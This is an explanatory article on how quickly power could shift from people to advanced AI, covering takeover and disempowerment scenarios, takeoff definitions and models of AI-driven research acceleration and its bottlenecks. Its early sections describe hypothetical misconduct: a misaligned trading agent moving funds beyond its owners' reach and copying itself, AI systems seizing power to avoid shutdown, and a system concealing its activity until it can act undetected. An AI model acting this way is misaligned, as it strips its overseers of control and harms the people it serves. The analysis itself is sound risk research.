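# How fast power could shift from humans to advanced AI, and what sets the pace

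## What a shift of power from people to AI means, and why it might be fast

A shift of power from people to artificial intelligence (AI) is a change after which AI systems, rather than people, largely determine what happens in the world. Writers have discussed the possibility since at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Much of the debate since then has been about speed. Governments could pass laws, find out which ones failed and try again if the shift took a century, but not if it took a month. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a fast shift would force institutions to settle large questions far faster than their procedures allow, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

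### Power and capability

Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, even when others oppose them. Capability is how well an AI system performs tasks. A system can easily be very capable and have little power. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to spend money, give an order or stop its owner from switching it off. It would gain power if someone gave it a bank account, or if it were also good enough at persuasion or at breaking into computers to get money by itself. So capability is one source of power, alongside money, legal authority, weapons and people's trust.

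In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two senses of power. "Power-to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and "power-over" is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. One party can gain power-to without anyone losing. A researcher who cures a cancer may grow rich, for example, and the patients gain too. But someone must lose when one party dominates another, meaning that it holds illegitimate power over them. Bales points out that we therefore can't infer that people will lose power just because AI systems gain it. That inference confuses the two senses by assuming that one party's gain in power is always another's loss. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power-to. Money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has some reason to acquire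 them.

Powerful AI therefore wouldn't necessarily leave people powerless, but Bales identifies two ways it could. AI systems might use their power-to to gain power over people, either to use human labour or to prevent anyone from shutting them down. Or they might take resources that people need, without trying to control anyone.

How much people would lose also varies. Bales distinguishes domination from "incapacitation", in which people lose the means to build decent daily lives, and from "disenfranchisement", in which humanity loses its say over where civilisation goes. Bales describes one scenario of disenfranchisement without incapacitation, in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. The severe outcomes are more likely if AI systems have goals with no limit in time or scale, such as making ever more money, rather than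 limited goals, such as advising on one stock trade in the next minute. Bales considers whether future systems will have such unlimited goals an open empirical question, and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

### Power to AI systems, or to the people who direct them

Suppose a trading firm lets an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human input, manage its funds. The agent is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Power passes from the firm to the agent when it moves the money to accounts the firm cannot reach, rents computers and runs copies of itself on them.

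Suppose a general gains control of the software behind an army's autonomous weapons and orders them to take the capital. A person would then hold the power, even though AI did the fighting. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that AI could make such a coup easier because machines built to obey won't mutiny over an unlawful order, as human soldiers may. It also describes a less visible route, in which a developer builds "secret loyalties" to itself into systems that the economy, the army and the government then adopt.

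Most citizens would lose out either way, which is probably why the two outcomes are so often confused. But they need different remedies. Making AI systems follow orders more reliably would have stopped the trading agent but helped the general. Bales's idea of disenfranchisement also covers only the first case, because under a dictator a human still makes the decisions. One outcome could lead to the other, since a ruler who depends on AI for soldiers and advice would be vulnerable if those systems turned out to have goals of their own.

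### Date, duration and warning

"How fast?" can mean how soon the shift begins, how long it takes, or how much warning people get before it becomes irreversible.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products and workplaces use it widely; and when it measurably changes economies or security. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

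How long a shift of power takes does not determine how much warning people get. A country might hand its power grid, courts and supply chains to AI over twenty years, in small and popular steps (a process some researchers call gradual disempowerment). If the last engineers who could run the grid without AI retire in the eighth year, the country can no longer reverse its decision, even though the handover has twelve years left. If nobody notices when that happens, people may get almost no warning despite the slow pace. A very fast shift could come with plenty of warning if researchers described a specific danger for fifteen years and parliaments held hearings about it before an AI system seized control over a weekend.

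In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, AI forecaster Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters for preventing a takeover is the point of no return, when people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it much. This could come years before the milestones that forecasters usually track, such as world output doubling in four years. If so, even a correct forecast of the visible takeover would overstate the time left to act.

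### Takeoff and its definitions

Most writing about speed focuses on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to artificial superintelligence (ASI). ASI is AI that is much better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, contains the classic argument for a fast shift. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". The result would be an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good*). He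 was wrong about the date, but that doesn't refute the mechanism. A more serious gap is that Good didn't say how long the explosion would take. Machines could improve machines slowly if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about ASI, opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph and then examines the growth rates that Good left out.

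The philosopher Nick Bostrom put durations on the idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The clock starts at human-level AI and stops at superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom's model of the process is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, optimization power grows with its intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in the same proportion, intelligence grows at a constant rate.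 Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different yardstick in 2018, based on the world economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The word "slow" is misleading, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% that Christiano took as the starting point. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked for the same pattern in estimates of world output that go back to long before agriculture. In nearly every case, a doubling in some number of years followed an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. The two apparent exceptions were both before 3000 BC, and one of them rests on sparse records. A slow takeoff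 in Christiano's sense would therefore fit the historical pattern, though the world economy would grow faster than it has at any time in living memory.

The labels are confusing in other ways too. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that readers take "slow" to mean a later date, when it describes the shape of the curve. Christiano had even suggested that slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, because weaker systems would already matter a great deal. Yudkowsky objected, in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), that the effects come sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and the date of that arrival depends on which view is right. The word "slow" also doesn't specify how long a takeoff would last. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast from a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able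 to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Progress is continuous throughout. Some people had called such a path slow, but it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Bostrom's and Christiano's measures can also give different results for the same events. Capability may leap inside a laboratory but leave output unchanged because nobody outside uses it yet. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI may also improve without any jump and yet affect the economy suddenly, because it starts as such a small part of output. In an invented example, the AI-driven part of the economy starts at 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3%. Total output then rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and more than 400%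 in the fourth. The first one-year doubling begins early in the third year, with no four-year doubling before it. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, although the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

Yudkowsky objects more strongly to measuring output, because he expects world output to stay on its usual trend, around 5% growth a year, until an AI system abruptly ends the world. Christiano's test would count that as a fast takeoff, but only afterwards. Anyone watching economic statistics for signs that people were losing power would see nothing unusual beforehand. This is a reason to treat output as one indicator of a shift in power rather than a measure of who holds it.

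### The argument for a fast shift

The case that power could move quickly rests on four premises.

1. **Capability can rise quickly.** If AI systems do most of the work of building better AI, years of progress might fit into months or weeks.
2. **Capability turns into power quickly.** AI systems might take power, for example by acquiring money or computers, or people might give it to them because they do the job better.
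3. **People's leverage shrinks as this happens.** Leverage is what people can withhold from AI, or the costs they can impose on it, to get acceptable terms. Labour that nobody needs is no longer worth withholding.
4. **Rivalry weakens the brakes.** Companies and states that would prefer to go carefully hurry because they fear a competitor will not wait.

People who reject the argument usually reject one of these, and the future they should then expect depends on which.

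Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" view, in which a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research from superintelligence, because new algorithms become harder to find or because hardware and data run short. People would then have years to study each generation of systems, but power could still shift suddenly if it depends on AI crossing a threshold. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI system that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything, and then has reason to act, though the improvement between those two points may be small.

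The shift would take longer if capability did not turn quickly into power. Companies might own superhuman systems for years while life outside went on much as before, because regulators had to approve the systems, someone had to build the robots and factories, and workers and voters resisted. Even Yudkowsky grants that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when most of the delay is bureaucratic, though he expects that to change once an AI system can get around the bureaucracy. A longer shift would not necessarily give people more warning. Sarma and colleagues point out that outsiders would see little of what was happening inside the laboratories until the companies decided to deploy their systems.

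If people keep their leverage, AI systems could gain a great deal of power-to and still have to bargain with them. Bales compares this to relations between countries, where trading for another nation's labour often takes fewer resources than going to war for it. If an AI system attacked, people would try to shut it down using whatever AI they still controlled, and if several AI systems were competing, people might ally with some against others. The production of the world's wealth could then shift to AI very fast and still leave people with a secure share. Bales adds that a system so far ahead that people neither threaten it nor do work it needs would have little reason to rule them, though it might still take the land and energy they depend on.

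The other premises describe what could happen if developers pressed on. Developers who saw the danger could instead test for longer, deploy less or wait, but rivalry discourages this because each has to consider that a rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Sarma and colleagues note that some firms may be spending heavily on AI without having concluded that transformative systems are near, because falling behind a competitor that built them first would be catastrophic. Anyone who denies the rivalry premise has to explain why companies and governments with that fear would hold back together.

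## How AI that does AI research can speed up its own improvement

The premise that AI capability can rise quickly depends mostly on AI research automation, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. An AI system that does AI research shortens the time needed to develop its successor, which may shorten the next round of development further. By contrast, an AI system that designs drugs may change medicine without speeding up the development of the next AI system.

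METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that some people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from better models to further improvements, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that does the work without people. Weak feedback has existed for years, so how fast power could shift to AI depends on how strong the feedback can get.

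### One trip around the loop

Suppose a company has AI systems that can do everything its human researchers do, and it sets thousands of copies to work on the code that trains and runs its models. Some copies find a way to run the current model with half the computing power, so the company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already owns. Others find a more efficient way to train, so the same chips produce a more capable model. The larger, more capable workforce then looks for the next improvement.

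Companies already get both kinds of gain from human research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives GPT-3.5 Turbo as an example of the kind that cuts costs, since it did roughly what GPT-3.5 did for less money.

Some earlier technologies also contributed to their own progress. Better chips, for example, have long helped engineers design still better chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could take over more of the work than those technologies did. A chip-design tool helps with some tasks and people do the rest. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

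AI can improve hardware too, but that loop is slow. A better chip design adds nothing to the research workforce until somebody has manufactured the chips and built a data centre for them, which typically takes years. Better software can run almost immediately on existing machines. According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it could take decades to develop a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months to improve a model's main training process, and seconds to improve the "scaffold", the ordinary software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. In six years, a three-year loop repeats twice and a three-month loop 24 times. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they leave the model itself unchanged.

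Much of the analysis is therefore about whether better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion, with compute held fixed. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion and points out that it would undermine the many AI governance proposals that rely on tracking chips or measuring training compute. AI could become far more capable without any increase in either.

### Diminishing returns

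*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that Good's intelligence explosion would not happen if improvements got harder to find faster than the workforce grew.

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour. Doubling the number of researchers also yields less than double the progress when they duplicate one another's work. Some kinds of improvement have a low ceiling. For example, if code already uses half of what a chip can deliver, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

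Today's models descend from Bostrom's formula, which divides optimization power (effort) by recalcitrance (difficulty). Ord describes an earlier model, from 1985, by the computer scientist Solomonoff. In it, AI systems that do research double the speed of computers, then run on the faster computers and do the next round of work in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and in the model speed becomes infinite after four years. Solomonoff left out recalcitrance by assuming that every doubling needs the same amount of work. Recent models usually borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. It includes a number for effort and a number for difficulty, and researchers can try to estimate both.

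### Why the threshold is r = 1

In the version that Chan and colleagues use, software improves according to

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company gets from a fixed amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, while at lower values it less than doubles it because researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

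If AI systems do all the research and compute stays fixed, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E with A and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. When λ = 1, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so growth speeds up as software improves. Growth stays at a steady rate if r is 1 and slows if r is below 1.

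r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose r is 1.5, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The second doubling needs about 1.59 times as much research as the first, because the easiest ideas have already been found. But twice as many AI researchers are now working on it, so it takes 1.59/2, or 0.79, times as long. If r is 0.7 instead, the second doubling needs 2.69 times as much research, so even with twice as many researchers it takes 1.35 times as long as the first.

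| r | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | about 26 months | about 3 weeks |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 5 years | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | about 27 years | about 7 years |

After ten doublings, software is about a thousand times as efficient, and with r = 1.5 progress is ten times as fast as it was at the start. Early on, it would be hard to tell from measurements of real progress whether r was 1.5 or 0.7, because the first two doublings take about 11 months with r = 1.5 and 14 months with r = 0.7.

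The equation also has the absurd consequence that, with r = 1.5, infinitely many later doublings fit into about 29 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects software to become infinitely efficient. Part of the problem is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, when each trip around the loop takes some time. If no trip can be shorter than a week, for example, only a limited number fit into any period, and each adds a limited gain. Growth can still be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened the trips, settle into a fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and then level off at some ceiling. That ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence, for example because even the best possible neural network is a poor design compared with something nobody has invented.

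Ord also points out that A stands for efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and does not directly describe AI getting smarter. Unlimited copies of a weak model might achieve very little. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could accelerate at "narrow" tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as speeding up code, while improving much more slowly at everything else. This would satisfy r > 1 but transfer less power to AI than the growth in A suggests, because a system that excels at optimising code may still be bad at running a company or winning people's trust.

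### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has a fully automated laboratory to study, so researchers estimate r from work that people have done. They compare how many times software efficiency and research effort each doubled over some period. They measure efficiency by how much compute it took to reach the same test score in different years.

The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, Forethought found estimates of about eight months for training and under four months for the cost of running a model, and settled on six months for both. It concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which would put r above 1.

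Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% intervals are wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. In those two fields, the data fit both an acceleration and a fade.

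Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and its spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled each year. They give compute two-thirds of the weight because it takes about that share of research budgets. Weighted this way, effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, so r is about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues get about 1 by assuming that efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year.

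The choice of data can move r across the threshold, and none of the data are good. Paper counts miss ideas that come from other fields. Many language models, for instance, use "residual connections", which owe a lot to computer vision. Company figures miss what companies learn from universities. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than companies' have, so Ho and Whitfill think that including them would raise r. For output, they have only an average rate of software progress and must assume that the rate stayed constant.

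The estimates of r may also be too high. They all come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and some software ideas only help much when there is a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains at large scale than at small scale. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may therefore attribute progress to software that depended on more chips, and that r would be lower if compute stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute contributes two-thirds of research effort and only the labour grows, all their paper-based estimates fall to a third of their size, which puts them all below 1.

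Smarter AI could push r back up. The equation counts researchers, but a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, making AI more capable would add more to the workforce than the equation accounts for.

The equation may also be the wrong one. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold in two or three years. Taken literally, it implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress at once, though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical analysis of existing data will add little. They recommend experiments instead, such as randomly giving research teams different amounts of compute and measuring how much they discover.

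### A year's progress in five weeks

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates to calculate how fast progress could become. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4, and each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

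They present this as what would happen if AI did all the research, r stayed at this level and no other bottleneck appeared. The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, and a workforce that large would presumably speed up progress from the first day.

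The value of λ is harder to defend. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never duplicated each other's work and even sped each other up. Ho and Whitfill call a value above 1 unrealistic. They say there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio between them is more reliable. But how quickly progress accelerates depends on λ as well as on r. With the same r and λ = 1, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast. If λ were 0.3, it would take about six years, and software would have to become roughly a trillion times as efficient along the way. An r above 1 therefore shows that progress would accelerate, but the acceleration could be so gradual that software reaches its limits before progress gets that fast.

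### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) deals with this by simulating many combinations of values. The simulation begins when AI can fully automate AI research. Compute stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses to check for safety or legal problems. Each run draws its values from these ranges:

| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
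|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace when the number of AI researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In Forethought's simple model of research, replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast would immediately make software progress about 15 times as fast. The extra researchers contribute a factor of 2.8 and the extra speed a factor of 5.5. Speed helps more because adding researchers leads to more duplicated work. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply an average speed-up of about 10 times. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

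Forethought starts its estimate of r at 1.4, a figure from computer vision, and adjusts it five times. It doubles the figure to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces smarter models, then raises it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. It lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new scales of hardware, each with its own easy ideas to find. Finally, it lowers the figure to 1.2 because it expects returns to worsen as software matures. The result is close to the starting figure only because large adjustments cancel out, and several of them are guesses. Without the doubling for smarter models, the same steps would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would fade.

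The most speculative assumption is how much software can improve. Forethought guesses that the first AI able to automate AI research will need about 10,000 times as much compute to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain. Further gains should be possible because the brain is probably far from optimal. A person takes in little data over a lifetime for a brain of that size, and spends much of that time on things unrelated to work. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

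In about 60% of the simulated explosions, AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and in about 40% it does so within four months. In about 20%, it makes at least ten years of progress within one year. A year of progress means the amount made in a year at the recent pace, about half of which came from more compute. Only software improves in the simulation, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. For comparison, getting from GPT-2, which could barely hold a conversation, to ChatGPT took about three years.

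From this Forethought draws a rough conclusion about the average pace over a year:

- **More than 3 times as fast** could easily happen. The immediate speed-up is probably large enough, and r is probably high enough to keep progress from slowing down too soon.
- **More than 10 times as fast** is possible but unlikely. Software would need a lot of room to improve, and r would have to stay high until software was close to its limits.
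- **30 times as fast** won't happen without a major paradigm shift, because it would otherwise need far larger gains in efficiency than Forethought thinks possible.

These speeds are well short of the transitions within days or weeks that Bostrom considered plausible.

Chan and colleagues leave out the immediate speed-up from automating research, so all their acceleration comes from the loop. At Forethought's median values, the loop hardly accelerates at all, since each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the last. Most of the compression comes from the jump in research speed when AI takes over the research, and r mainly determines how long the new pace lasts. The 3-fold result is therefore less sensitive to r than it might seem. Someone who thinks r is slightly below 1 could still expect several years of progress in one year if they accept that full automation would immediately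 make research much faster.

Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers. Holding compute fixed probably makes them too low, since companies would keep buying chips. Assuming a sudden switch to full automation could make them too high, because earlier AI systems would already have used up more of the easy improvements. But a version of the model in which AI takes over gradually gave the same overall result.

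### The loop before full automation

AI could start to accelerate its own progress while people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when this acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that progress would speed up even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Gaining one point takes about 15% more software efficiency. If efficiency rises in proportion to research effort (r = 1), that takes about 15% more effort. So the acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

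Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point AI models gain in capability makes researchers 9% more productive. They base this on a 2026 report from Anthropic's staff that AI made them four times as productive, by which time the company's models had gained 16 points since a time when the benefit was close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated, which would make the true figure lower than 9%. They also think the figure is rising, because recent models have helped research much more than early ones did.

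This result also depends on r. If r were 1.7, which is within the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 9%, and the loop would already be at the point of sustaining itself. METR, summarising the work, says the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the rate of software progress, and that it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ord is more sceptical, and said in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing "probably".

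It might also be hard to notice when the loop passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, which grows once each case leads to more than one new case on average. An epidemic can pass that point while there are still few patients, and improvements in AI could likewise start to build on each other before the overall pace visibly changed. Progress can also be very fast below the threshold, for example because companies are buying many more chips, so the pace alone doesn't show whether AI has begun to drive its own improvement.

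## What could hold the feedback loop back

Even with r above 1, progress could stall because of bottlenecks that extra AI researchers can't remove. The possible bottlenecks Chan and colleagues discuss are a shortage of compute for experiments, a shortage of training data, tasks that AI can't do, and steps that take months however many researchers are working.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it, which takes chips. Suppose a company automates its research and has a thousand times as many researchers, but no more chips. Each researcher then has a thousandth of the compute they had before. They might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from each one, or most of them might spend most of their time waiting for compute.

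Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine compute and labour in a standard formula:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is compute for research, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort. With γ at two-thirds, the weight that Ho and Whitfill gave compute, the formula gives these results:

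| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the researchers and the same compute | Ceiling with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | 5.1 times |
| 1 | 10 times | none |
| 2.58 | about 170 times | none |

If σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion only requires r to exceed 1, and compute doesn't affect that threshold. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has two-thirds of the weight, r has to exceed 3. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires software to get so much easier to improve as it gets better that even a human team of constant size would make accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible.

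One estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute and staff can replace each other, uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff in that period. If the two are easy to swap, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. Compute per employee rose proportionally more than the relative price changed, which gives a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

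But the best models also grew much larger over the decade. Perhaps companies bought so much compute because an experiment has to be nearly as large as the best model to show anything useful. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Each such experiment had become more expensive relative to staff, and they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

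If useful experiments have to grow with frontier models, better software would not let an AI company run more of them on the same chips. It would reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but it would also let the company train a better frontier model, so the next useful experiment would have to be larger.

Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow like this. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but also that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for extrapolation. If a run a thousandth the size of the frontier model is informative enough, a company can do a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. That isn't enough by itself to sustain the explosion, because a fixed thousandfold saving raises the limit only once. AI researchers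 would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. They might also find improvements that need no experiments, or approaches to AI that need less compute.

I wouldn't put much weight on either value of σ, and neither do Whitfill and Wu.

They had only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed, which could make the −0.10 badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

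Cunningham and colleagues, writing a year later, call the findings on substitution inconclusive and offer no better estimate. They suggest that companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers may already be changing, because AI systems that do research also need compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

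### Training data

Models learn from examples, and a larger research workforce doesn't automatically produce more of them. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, new internet data will probably appear too slowly to keep AI improving even at today's pace. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate tasks, but an expert may struggle to show a system how to do something better than any human can.

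One way around the shortage of data is to let models generate their own attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Much of AI research is similar, since an AI agent can change the training code and see whether the model learns faster. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A data shortage could therefore leave the feedback loop running while AI improved much more slowly at other kinds of work.

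The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues that researchers can make better data themselves. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes his study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the main stage of training, than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Machine-learning researchers do that work without help from experts in other fields, so automated researchers could presumably do it too. The study doesn't cover the private data that companies buy from experts, which may matter more for skills that are hard to check.

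Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, objects that somebody has to define success before AI can pursue it. In Wu's view, most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague aim into a score that a system can't cheat on. Patel replies that good measures of general ability already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that improve one measure often help elsewhere. The transformer, for instance, began as a way to improve translation. But Patel grants that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem and still can't do a video editor's job, so success on checkable problems has not yet carried over to everything.

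### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 10 of them are spent on work that only people can do. If AI does the rest 10 times as fast, the project takes 19 days, about a fivefold speedup. If AI does it 100 times as fast, the project takes about 11 days. Even if AI does it instantly, the project takes 10 days, so the speedup can't exceed tenfold. The maximum speedup is 1 divided by the share of the work that can't be sped up, so it is twofold if that share is half and a hundredfold if it is 1%.

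People still do some of the most important work. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes AI agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas. But people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI is uncertain how far and how fast automation will go, and sees reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

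The same arithmetic applies to the models that researchers build. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system whose efficiency depends on two processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each process uses half the compute, reducing one's use to almost nothing only halves the total. Progress would then come in a "growth spurt" that ended when the other process accounted for most of the compute.

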